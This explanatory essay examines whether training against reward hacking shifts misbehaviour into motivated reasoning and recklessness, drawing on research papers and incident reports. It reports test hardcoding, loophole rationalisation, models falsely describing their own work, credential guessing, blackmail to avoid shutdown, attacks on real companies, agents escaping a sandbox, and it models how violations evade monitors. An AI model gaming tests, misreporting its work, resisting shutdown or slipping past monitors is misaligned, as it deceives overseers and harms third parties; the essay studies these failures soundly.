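# Does training against reward hacking shift misbehaviour into motivated reasoning and imprudence?

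## What is being asked

Reward hacking, or cheating, is when a model gets a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Developers of large language models train them not to do it. Some researchers suspect that this training removes only the cheating that a model openly recognises as cheating, and that the rest survives as arguments that the rules allow a shortcut or as carelessness about the harm a shortcut may do. Other researchers think that the training works, or that cheating and its supposed replacements have the same source and will increase or decrease together.

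Suppose a coding model has to repair a faulty program, and automatic tests check the repair. One test contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it. The model can still pass by writing that test's expected answer straight into the program, which programmers call hardcoding. Suppose it does this three times. In one case, the model writes in its reasoning that it cannot pass the test honestly and will cheat. In another, it argues that the instructions ask only for passing tests and do not forbid special cases, so a special case is allowed. In the third, it does not mention the issue in its reasoning. The program and the score are the same each time. A developer who searches the reasoning for admissions of cheating will find only one of the three cases. If further training makes the admissions disappear, the developer still has to find out whether the hardcoding has stopped too.

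Models do make lawyerly arguments like the one about special cases. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed training records while investigating a set of security incidents. In the records of one model, Claude Mythos 5, it found the model reasoning that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules and then treating it as acceptable.

### Reward, and how models hack it

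A language model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describe in simple terms: the model attempts tasks that a developer sets, and a reward function scores the attempts. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt counts according to how far it lies from the average of its group:

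advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With the broken test, if two of eight attempts hardcode the answer and score 1 while six honest attempts fail and score 0, the mean is 0.25. The hardcoding attempts then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the honest ones about −0.6. The formula doesn't account for how an attempt got its score or what the model wrote about it during the attempt.

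An environment is a training task together with its scoring, and it is exploitable when a model can satisfy the scoring without doing the task as intended. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the technical paper behind Hu and colleagues' post. Their model receives a list of whole numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. It submits code for both a solution and a test of that solution, and earns full reward if the solution passes the submitted test. The model can therefore cheat in at least three ways: replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears only once, or swapping in an easier problem. When Ward and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on this task with no countermeasure, it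 learned to replace the test in most of its attempts.

Reward hacking is a behaviour, but it is easily confused with a motive, reward-seeking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (December 2026), Alex Meinke of the testing organisation Apollo Research defines reward hacking as unintended actions that bring high reward, and reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would score well and acting on the answer. Meinke gives the example of a model that notices it could hardcode its unit tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and refrains. That model seeks reward but does not hack. In contrast, an old game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points was hacking without any concept of reward. The distinction matters when counting hacks, because the count can fall without any change in motive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking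 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a similar trap from earlier research, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin.

Most evidence about motive comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. In the coding case, only the chain of thought distinguishes the three occasions. But it is incomplete because, as Anthropic notes, models do not always write down everything they are thinking. And if reward depends on what the chain of thought contains, a model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning while acting as before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this worry as the reason the company tries to keep the chain of thought out of training, and reports that a fraction of its runs had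 trained on it by accident. So a fall in openly labelled hacks, those that a model describes in its reasoning as cheating, a violation or a workaround, could mean that models cheat less or only that they label it less often.

### Four ways to train against it

"Training against reward hacking" covers several different interventions, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same side effects.

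The most direct remedy is to repair the tasks. If the developer corrects the broken test, a genuine solution passes and hardcoding gains nothing over it, whatever justification the model might have produced. This is laborious at scale. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding more and more disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration, and returned those to use only after repair. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

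A developer can also leave the task as it is and penalise detected hacks. A monitor, which may be another language model or a simple keyword search, reads the attempts, and those it flags lose reward. Ward and colleagues gave their arithmetic task a monitor that recognised replaced tests and no other hack. Under the penalty the model stopped replacing tests, but it deleted the check on the numbers in about 26% of its attempts, against 1.6% before reinforcement learning, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The experiment used a small model and a deliberately limited monitor, and one hack replaced another, which is a narrower result than a shift into self-serving argument. Still, it shows that a penalty can shift misbehaviour as well as remove it. If a monitor relied on admissions in the chain of thought, it would miss the model that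 argues for its special case.

Teaching rules or character targets the model's general conduct rather than individual tasks. The developer writes down how the model should behave and trains it towards that document, usually on example conversations in which a model behaves accordingly. Anthropic researchers working on this method acknowledge that it can fail when the model meets situations unlike the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from one such failure, in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI has tried a version with reinforcement learning that mixes a small share of data on what it calls beneficial traits into ordinary training, and reports that the improvement spread well beyond that data. These methods don't fix the exploitable tasks, so a model may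 learn a rule against cheating in one part of its training and be rewarded for breaking it in another. Much of the case for displacement depends on that conflict.

The last approach is to reward a model for stopping. Anthropic builds "alignment environments" by adding a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task so that it can't be completed properly. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In the coding case, this would mean reporting that the test is wrong and leaving it failed. Provided the scoring catches both, the model earns nothing for a shortcut it justifies with a clever argument or one it takes without thinking. The risk is that a model trained this way may stop too soon. Anthropic had weak early evidence that such environments made a model lazier, though it later doubted that they were a major cause.

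A related technique, inoculation prompting, is sometimes grouped with these methods. Developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, hoping that it will then not learn worse behaviour from hacking. The commentator thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, quotes the abstract of a 2025 Anthropic paper that lists this as one of three effective remedies, along with preventing the hacks and making safety training more varied. But inoculation prompting aims only to stop hacking from leading to worse behaviour, and the model may keep hacking throughout training.

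Large developers use several of these methods at once and change them between models. When a new model cheats less and its motivated reasoning increases or decreases, it is hard to tell which method was responsible. Controlled experiments that vary a single method are therefore better evidence on this question than comparisons between released models, even though the experiments mostly use smaller models and artificial tasks.

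### Three hypotheses

The displacement hypothesis is that suppressing openly labelled hacks raises the rate of other misbehaviour, especially motivated reasoning and imprudence. Motivated reasoning is arguing towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. Imprudence is acting without checking what one should check, or without giving possible harm due weight.

The real-reduction hypothesis is that openly labelled hacks fall and other misbehaviour does not rise.

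The common-cause hypothesis is that hacking, motivated reasoning and imprudence rise and fall together because the same training produces them.

Displacement is plausible because, as long as a shortcut is rewarded, training favours whatever reasoning leads to it, and penalising one sort of reasoning leaves the others in place. We would expect real reduction wherever the shortcut is no longer rewarded. Experiments already support the common-cause view. In 2025 Anthropic researchers showed that models which learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute has since tried to reproduce the effect outside a company's own training system. The title of the team's report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, suggests a partial success. If learning to hack leads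 to other misbehaviour in this way, reducing hacking in training should reduce the other misbehaviour too, whereas displacement predicts that it would increase.

More than one of the three could be true, each of a different method. A penalty that misses some kinds of misbehaviour might shift misbehaviour into those kinds, while repairs to the tasks might reduce every kind. Researchers also don't yet agree on how to measure the pressures involved. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The paper says in its summary that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion.

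### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Its September assessment identified two recurring faults. One was "biased reasoning", which a post of 31 August had called motivated reasoning. The other was recklessness, a readiness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. These are roughly what displacement predicts, and they were revealed a few months after the company had worked hard to remove cheating from its training.

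Anthropic instead hypothesises that the incidents happened partly because it had failed to remove all the exploitable tasks, and it suspects that worse would have happened without the clean-up. This is close to the common-cause view, though Anthropic says it does not regard cheating in training as the only cause. We cannot tell from the timing alone which reading is right.

Meanwhile, plain cheating seemed to be getting rarer, at least in some tests, though Hu and colleagues point out that the documents published with recent leading models still record reward hacking. In November the outside tester peralice ran Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 through a benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cheating rate of about 0% on almost every task and about 10% on average, against an average of about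 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in the remaining cases, Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences affected what the code did. It also cheated on a standard programming task with a weak grader. After a couple of days' work, peralice's tentative impression was that Fable 5.2 misdescribes its work and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

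On the definitions above, that would count as real reduction, since one kind of misbehaviour fell and the others stayed level, though this may not reassure a user whose model misreports its own code. Some of the fall may also come from the model avoiding cheating when it recognises a test. In one environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

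## Motivated reasoning, rationalised shortcuts and imprudence

To test for displacement, researchers have to recognise motivated reasoning and imprudence. Both are harder to spot than a replaced test, because a convenient argument may be honest and a risky act may rest on a sensible guess. The idea of motivated reasoning comes from psychology, where researchers have long disputed how to prove it occurs.

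### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the correct answer, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Both count as motivation in this sense, but people who accuse someone of motivated reasoning usually have directional goals in mind.

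People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their bias affects how they search for that support. Students who want to believe that they will do well may remember more of their past successes than their failures, or come up with a theory that their own type of personality favours success. They don't notice that they would have remembered other things if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". They often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong enough.

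Motivated reasoning therefore needs material to work with, and a vague instruction provides more of it than a clear one.

In the 1970s, critics argued that psychologists could explain every experiment on motivated reasoning without appealing to motives, because people's existing beliefs might make flattering conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda responded by examining how goals change which beliefs and rules a person uses. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on accuracy goals, which made mistakes matter more without making any answer more attractive. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. A late reminder to be careful may therefore not undo a biased reading, at least in people.

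### Definitions for language models

It is unclear whether a language model has wishes, so researchers mostly define motivated reasoning in models by an inclination instead of a wish. The definition given earlier, in which the model is already inclined towards its conclusion, comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). The inclination may be just a habit that earlier training rewarded.

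Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, use a definition closer to Kunda's, in which the reasoner has a desired outcome in mind and works towards it, for instance by stressing the reasons in favour and playing down those against. They trained a small model to prefer certain answers and then gave it written principles that called for the opposite, so they knew which answers it favoured before it began to reason. A second model scored each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), looking for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. One author also scored 50 examples by hand and was within a point of the model's score on 46. The definition is therefore usable, at least when the judge can see the principles and the model under study is weak.

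Khursheed and colleagues count a model's reasoning as motivated only when it argues that the model's rules do not cover the request. In the example that gives their paper its title, a model helping with a shiv, an improvised blade, reasoned that it was "just a small weapon". Another model, asked how to use stolen card details, cited its rule against causing serious harm and reasoned that the rule did not cover a non-lethal crime. They don't count a model that treats the same request as an ordinary optimisation problem and never mentions a rule, though it may do just as much harm. The related term "policy misuse" describes a model reinterpreting its own rules to justify breaking them.

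Anthropic defines biased reasoning in two ways. When it assesses incidents, the term means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying the model's actions. To search training records, it used a language-model classifier that looked for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. Acknowledging cheating counts as recognising a constraint. The incident definition mainly concerns facts, such as whether a network is real, while the classifier mainly finds arguments about rules. The classifier could therefore miss a model that badly misread a network but never recognised a constraint.

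The narrowest definition is experimental. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions. They count a response as motivated reasoning when the model's answer moves to the hinted option and its chain of thought justifies that option without acknowledging the hint. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model began its chain of thought, the probes predicted motivated reasoning about as well as a language model that read the entire chain. This is good support for the word "already" in the definition, since the activity carried information about the outcome before the argument began. But the test only counts cases where the model leaves out the hint, so it cannot find motivated reasoning in which the model openly states the cause.

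A rationalised shortcut is an act in which the model takes an unintended route to success after arguing that the rules permit it or do not apply. Such shortcuts often result from motivated reasoning, but they can also result from an honest reading of a badly written rule. Motivated reasoning can also occur without a shortcut, as when a model talks itself into giving up.

### Error, lying and hidden intent

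A model can reach a convenient conclusion by mistake. To test for motivated reasoning, one can check whether the model's mistakes tend to favour one conclusion and whether that bias disappears when the model has nothing to gain. Anthropic tried a version of this test on an internal research model that had examined the real internet during a security exercise and decided that it was a replica. A separate copy of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, took 66% of them as signs of the real internet, while the original had taken only 31% that way.

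The objection from the 1970s also applies here. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one when the evidence is unclear. This cannot account for the whole gap, because the separate copy had gone through the same training. But the model doing the task also had instructions stating that it had no internet access, and a reasoner that trusts its instructions will discount some evidence against them. A cleaner test would keep the evidence and the instructions fixed and change only whether a real internet connection means abandoning the task. If the model reads the same certificate as genuine when it can continue either way, the motive explains the difference.

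Lying requires a speaker to assert something it doesn't believe. Howe and Carroll distinguish whether a model "says what it thinks" from whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A model may sincerely believe its own distorted argument and report it in full. It may also write careful, sound reasoning that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a separate category, "lying about its own work", for episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. A reviewer can check this against the record without settling what the model believed, though a contradiction doesn't prove that the model knew its report was false. With motivated reasoning, the report and the record may agree, and the fault lies in the argument connecting them.

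Some excuses are hard to classify as either lies or motivated reasoning. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 leaving large tasks unfinished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the models would often call it future work or falsely claim to be short of time. The post says it is hard to tell whether the models believed these excuses. Yet when someone asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The model could therefore retrieve the truth when asked, but this doesn't show that the truth played any part while it was composing the excuse, so the admission alone doesn't establish that the excuse was a lie.

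A model with hidden intent, by contrast, pursues a goal of its own and conceals it, for example by sabotaging work it appears to be helping with. The misbehaviour in the Redwood post is aimed at appearing to succeed at the assigned task, and the author attributes it to "subconscious" drives combined with motivated reasoning, not to intentional sabotage. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its security incidents. The difference matters for monitoring because a model that conceals a goal has reason to keep it out of its chain of thought, whereas Khursheed and colleagues found the arguments about harmful requests written out where a monitor could look for them. However, such arguments can also persuade the monitor, as often happened with a small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments.

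### When the rule is vague

Cases are hardest to judge when the instructions are ambiguous. In November 2026, Hoang (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra plays a single game of chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test concerned "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra also had access to Stockfish, a chess engine. It used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

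Hoang was not convinced that this was cheating, because OpenAI trains Astra to use tools and a model might reasonably think its ability includes the tools available to it. So Hoang changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short file that defined this as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not forbid engines, but in five games Astra read the definition first, never used the engine and lost every time. Hoang then tried 41 configurations of the prompt to find something shorter. Asking about "your own reasoning", with no file attached, reduced engine use to one game in ten. With a linked file that read only "Your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in three games in ten.

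Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that the results weaken the case that Astra knew it was breaking a rule. They do, but they don't rule out motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner would probably also have stopped using the engine. On Kunda's account, it needs a justification that an observer could accept, and the definition removes that justification. Counts of engine use don't show whether Astra's first reading of the phrase was honest or convenient. Its silence doesn't settle the question either, since a model that thought the engine was allowed had no special reason to mention it. One could ask a copy of Astra that has no game to win whether a test of its chess ability allows an engine. If the copy says no while the player argues for yes, the player's reading is motivated.

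In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that the distinction does little to help users. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which one worked, but someone relying on a model has to know in advance that it will do what they meant. This is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't refute the point about motive. The games were reward hacks in the sense used here, because the testers wanted Astra to choose its own moves. Whether they were also rationalised shortcuts depends on Astra's reasoning before it opened the engine.

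Developers face the same ambiguity in training. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying credentials, and training favoured models that guessed them. In a follow-up evaluation, every production Claude model it tested tried to guess the credentials on every task. An instruction to complete a task does not forbid trying "admin" as a password, but most employers would expect to be asked first. Anthropic says that in such complex settings its classifiers often cannot determine whether something should count as a reward hack.

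### Eight forms of biased reasoning

Anthropic's classifier flagged only a few per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. Anthropic sorted the flagged episodes into eight forms and published a short sample of each. The shares below are of flagged episodes.

| Form | Share | What the model did in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests won't check this" | 42.1% | Called force-quitting a program technically a violation, but noted that the grading covers only the final state of a file |
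| Manufactured excuse to give up | 18.6% | Called a task infeasible, reconsidered, then declared it impossible |
| Answer-key guessing | 15.5% | Settled on 7 as correct, then answered 6 because the answer key probably says 6 |
| Finding a loophole | 12.7% | Decided that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules and treated it as acceptable |
| Explaining away failures | 10.5% | Could not work out why a test failed and dismissed it as an unrelated glitch |
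| "This isn't real" | 0.5% | Made up a missing card verification number because the environment was simulated |
| Rationalising after the fact | 0.1% | Noticed that it had used a forbidden method, said it was too late and carried on with a technical excuse |
| Safety concern argued away | 0.1% | Ran a program despite a security warning because it was only an image optimiser |

The largest form is mostly openly labelled, reward-seeking hacking rather than motivated reasoning. In the sample, the model already calls its act a violation and argues mainly that the grading will not cover it, which may well be true. Kunda's reasoners adjust a belief to fit what they want, but this model keeps its belief that the act is a violation and goes ahead anyway. The hack counts as reward-seeking because the model acts on a prediction about its grader. Only the remark after that argument, that the instructions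 are just there to prevent mishaps, looks like rationalisation.

Answer-key guessing does not fit motivated reasoning well either. The model believes the answer is 7 but gives 6 because it expects the answer key to contain 6, and its reasoning about the key may be sound. Knowingly giving an answer it believes is wrong is closer to lying than to self-persuasion, although the model writes out all of this reasoning in its chain of thought.

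Together these two forms make up 57.6% of the flagged episodes. If the samples are typical, more than half of what Anthropic counts as biased reasoning in training is not motivated reasoning in the psychological sense. The evidence for this is thin, because there is only one sample per form and the episodes within a form surely vary. The overlap still matters for the displacement hypothesis, because the classifier counts both admitted violations and loophole arguments, so a model could shift from admitting violations to arguing for loopholes without changing the total.

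Excuses for giving up, loopholes and explained-away failures account for another 41.8%, and the label fits them much better. Each has an innocent counterpart, since some tasks are impossible, some shortcuts are allowed and some tests do fail at random. If the model that gave up found nothing new between its second thoughts and its final verdict, it returned to the convenient answer without a reason. Giving up does not produce a shortcut, because the model abandons the task. The loophole sample is more damning than the chess games, because a model that appeals to the letter of a rule has probably noticed that it is going against the rule's intent. Rerunning a failing test is often easy, so a model that calls the failure random without doing so has settled on a convenient explanation and neglected to check it.

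The rare forms are borderline cases. In the "this isn't real" case, the model was right that the website was a mock-up. Anthropic worries about models going from "this is a simulation" to "so anything goes", since they may not reliably tell simulations from real systems. When a model rationalises after the fact, its argument cannot have caused the original breach, so only the decision to carry on counts as a rationalised shortcut. The image optimiser case involves both motivated reasoning and imprudence, because the model plays down a warning and then takes the risk that the warning described.

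### Failing to ask and failing to weigh

An agent can be imprudent without rationalising what it does. It may fail to check something or fail to weigh the harm it could cause, and Anthropic's term "recklessness" mostly describes the second failure. In its system card, Anthropic measures a version of this as "reckless tool-use", meaning consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse. It measures ignoring explicit constraints separately, which makes sense because an agent can wreck a database that nobody told it to leave alone, or break a rule about file names without endangering anything.

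In one of the security exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company without asking whether it had permission. Its instructions named a fictional company as the target, but it found a real one with a nearly identical name, recognised it as real and assumed that anything reachable from the exercise network belonged to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the reruns. Yet it always conceded that it lacked permission when researchers asked two questions it could easily have asked itself: who exactly had granted permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system.

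A calculation with invented values shows what proper weighing involves. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 if the target is simulated, and that acting against a real target does harm worth 100. If p is the probability that the target is real, then

expected value of acting = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

Refusing to act is worth 0, so acting pays only if p is below 1/101, or just under 1%.

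Mythos 5 gave estimates of this kind when Anthropic questioned it about a real incident, in which the model was preparing to upload malicious software to a public repository that it took for a simulation. When asked how likely it was that its target was real, it said 5%. When asked why it was then going ahead, it called the 5 a lazy hedge and said the true figure was 1 to 2% or less. The expected value of acting is −4.05 at 5% and −1.02 at 2%, so acting on either estimate would be imprudent even if the model sincerely held it. At exactly 1% the expected value is still −0.01, so acting has a positive expected value only if "or less" means at least slightly below 1%.

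The lower estimate came in response to a challenge, without new evidence about the target, as one would expect of motivated reasoning. But a careless first guess followed by an honest correction would look the same in a single exchange. The model also wrote that its next step was only to register a throwaway account, and that it would stop if it met genuine-looking identity checks. The calculation therefore applies to the upload, not the registration. It also does not show that 5% is always too high a risk. If the harm were weighted at 10 instead of 100, acting would have positive expected value at any probability below 1/11, or about 9%.

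The same figures show why checking is a separate duty. Suppose the model puts the probability of a real target at 0.5%. Acting at once is then worth 0.495, so a model that does so has weighed the harm correctly. But if a test could reveal for certain whether the target is real, testing first and acting only when safe would be worth 0.995 minus any value lost by testing. The test is worth running if that loss is less than half the value of the task, and a model that skips it is then imprudent even though its estimate and its weighing of the harm are sound.

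Motivated reasoning and imprudence can occur separately. Anthropic's internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, testing whether the internet it had reached was real, then interpreted the results in favour of continuing. Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that the company was real but did not check whether it had permission. In replays where a notice on the company's system stated that access was not permitted, it mostly left the site alone, so it did not rationalise its way past every obstacle, although its assumption about the exercise was arguably convenient.

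Motivated reasoning can be harmless. In one of Howe and Carroll's tasks, the model had to choose between a payoff now and a larger one later, under principles that favoured the larger. It took the immediate payoff, which put nobody at risk, and argued that "I may not even need it in a year". Training could remove such arguments and leave a model just as ready to attack a stranger's server. A developer who searched only for suspicious arguments would also miss a model that misbehaves without making one.

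## The argument that reward selects for rationalisation

The case for displacement does not require a model that plans to deceive anyone. It rests on which attempts training rewards, and it has five premises:

1. Some training tasks still pay for cheating.
2. Training punishes recognised cheating more reliably than it punishes the act itself.
3. The model has learned that cheating is wrong, so it resists cheating openly, or training punishes it when it does.
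4. Reasoning that reaches the same act under an innocent description escapes both the resistance and the punishment.
5. The habit carries over to deployment.

The first four premises imply that rationalised shortcuts become more common during training as open cheating becomes rarer. The fifth extends this to the deployed model. Each premise can be disputed, but the incentive behind them is simple enough to calculate.

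### The incentive to break a rule unnoticed

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they searched for the benchmark's solutions. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Bengio, Metger and Baum (2026) argue that models break safety instructions they appear to understand, as these agents did, because their training concentrates on reward. They analyse an agent that earns positive reward for accomplishing a mission and negative reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more reward on average than obedience after the penalties, training can favour what they call an instrumental interpretation of the rules, in which the agent treats a rule as an obstacle to get round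 and ignores what the rule reveals about its author's intentions.

A model that treats the rule "do not edit the tests" as evidence would infer that the developer wants a working program, and so would not hardcode the expected answer either. If it treated the rule as an obstacle, it would learn only to leave the test file alone.

Let a success earn R and a detected violation cost P. If violations succeed with probability v and honest attempts with probability h, and the monitor detects violations with probability d, then

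expected reward of a violation = vR − dP

expected reward of honest work = hR

and a violation pays better whenever dP < (v − h)R.

The following illustration uses invented values. Success adds 1 to the reward and a detected violation subtracts 2. The monitor detects most violations that the model describes as violations, but few of those that it describes as permitted. The last column shows the results if the developer fixes the task so that violations never succeed.

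| Approach | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Expected reward | Expected reward after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open violation | 0.9 | 60% | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Rationalised violation | 0.9 | 10% | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Before the repair, rationalised violation is the best choice, and the penalty makes open violation the worst. After the repair, rationalised violation still does better than open violation, but honest work does better than both. Honest work becomes the better choice once a rationalised violation's chance of success drops below 0.5, so the repair doesn't have to make violations impossible.

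Displacement also depends on the size of the penalty. With these detection rates, a penalty below 1 leaves both kinds of violation with a higher expected reward than honesty, a penalty between 1 and 6 deters only the open kind, and a penalty above 6 deters both. The prediction of displacement therefore applies when the penalty is moderate and an innocent description can mislead the monitor.

A developer could also improve the monitor. If it caught more than 30% of rationalised violations, honest work would earn the highest expected reward at the original penalty. Bengio, Metger and Baum accept that better monitors help, but they argue that further training can also make the agent better at evading them. A new style of excuse that the improved monitor caught only 10% of the time would again earn an expected reward of 0.7. They call this a cat-and-mouse game, and they doubt that developers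 can risk losing even once when agents are capable of major harm.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives similar conditions from evolutionary theory. Hochberg calls cheating "concealed" if the monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason, so a rationalised shortcut counts whenever its argument misleads the monitor. In this model a detected cheat forfeits its reward and pays no further fine. Cheating has a small cost k, and concealing it has an additional cost c. Concealed cheating beats overt cheating when

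detection rate of overt cheating − detection rate of concealed cheating > c

and on tasks that the agent cannot solve honestly, it disappears only if

detection rate of concealed cheating > 1 − c − k

If each cost is 2% of the reward, the monitor has to catch more than 96% of concealed cheating. Hochberg's second, more encouraging result is that a penalty can restore honest effort when the agent is confident that it can solve the task. In one worked example, concealed cheating is the better choice only if the agent thinks the task has more than an 8% chance of being unsolvable.

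Displacement should therefore be concentrated in tasks that are very hard or broken. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its benchmark, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their shared message board. Because this was a test and not a training run, it shows which tasks tempted the agents but not what training selected.

### Rewarding an argument that nobody scores

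Developers often try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but Bengio, Metger and Baum argue that reward can still favour motivated reasoning. This can happen, for example, because the reasoning comes before the act and affects how likely the act is. In group relative policy optimisation, the advantage of an attempt applies to everything the model wrote during it, so training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before highly rewarded acts.

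Suppose, again with invented values, that the monitor looks only at acts and catches 10% of violations however the model describes them. A violation is then worth 0.7 and honest work 0.3. When the model calls the shortcut cheating, its earlier safety training limits it to taking the shortcut 20% of the time, compared with 90% when it argues that the rules allow it.

expected reward after calling it cheating = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

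expected reward after rationalising = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The reward favours rationalising even though nothing in it refers to rationalising. The whole advantage comes from the model's reluctance to do what it has called cheating. A model that went ahead equally often whether or not it had called the action cheating would gain nothing from an excuse, while one that always backed off after calling it cheating would gain the most, at 0.66 against 0.3. On this account, teaching a rule more thoroughly without fixing the tasks increases this advantage, provided that the model still sometimes rationalises.

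A participant in the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* says that, in general, rewarding outcomes strengthens the reasoning patterns that are good at achieving them. Another participant objects that developers could reward a good outcome only when the model reached it by principled reasoning, for example by having a grader judge how well the whole transcript fits the model's constitution. This would weaken the incentive in the calculation above if the grader could tell sound arguments from convenient ones. But it would also make the reward depend on the chain of thought again, and an argument that the rules permit a shortcut is already the sort of text that a careless grader would approve.

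### How far the premises hold

The first premise has the best support. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes models trained on tasks where breaking a restriction increased the reward. In one task, the reward measured verified work, and the model could do more of it by using resources without authorisation. Training improved the model's work with and without the restriction, but where the restriction applied, violations that increased the reward rose sharply. In another task, the reward depended on reports of repairs. The reported score approached its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. Training also led to violations on some tasks where the untrained model had committed none.

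Developers can answer that they repair such tasks when they find them, and the displacement argument does not apply where a repair succeeds. But they mostly repair the flaws that their monitors reveal, and Hochberg points out that repair may therefore also favour cheating that monitors cannot detect. Some of Anthropic's flawed tasks remained even after its month-long clean-up. The unauthorised resources are also a harder problem than a broken test, because the extra work was genuine and would pass a check of the finished product.

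Whether training punishes cheating more reliably when the model recognises it as cheating depends on how the developer enforces the rules. Additional hidden tests would catch a hardcoded answer whatever the model wrote about it. Some developers also avoid punishing what their monitors find. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards of samples flagged by its misalignment monitors unchanged, because penalising them might select for concealment. Under that policy a flag doesn't reduce the reward for open cheating, so this monitor gives the model no reason to rationalise its cheating or to stop.

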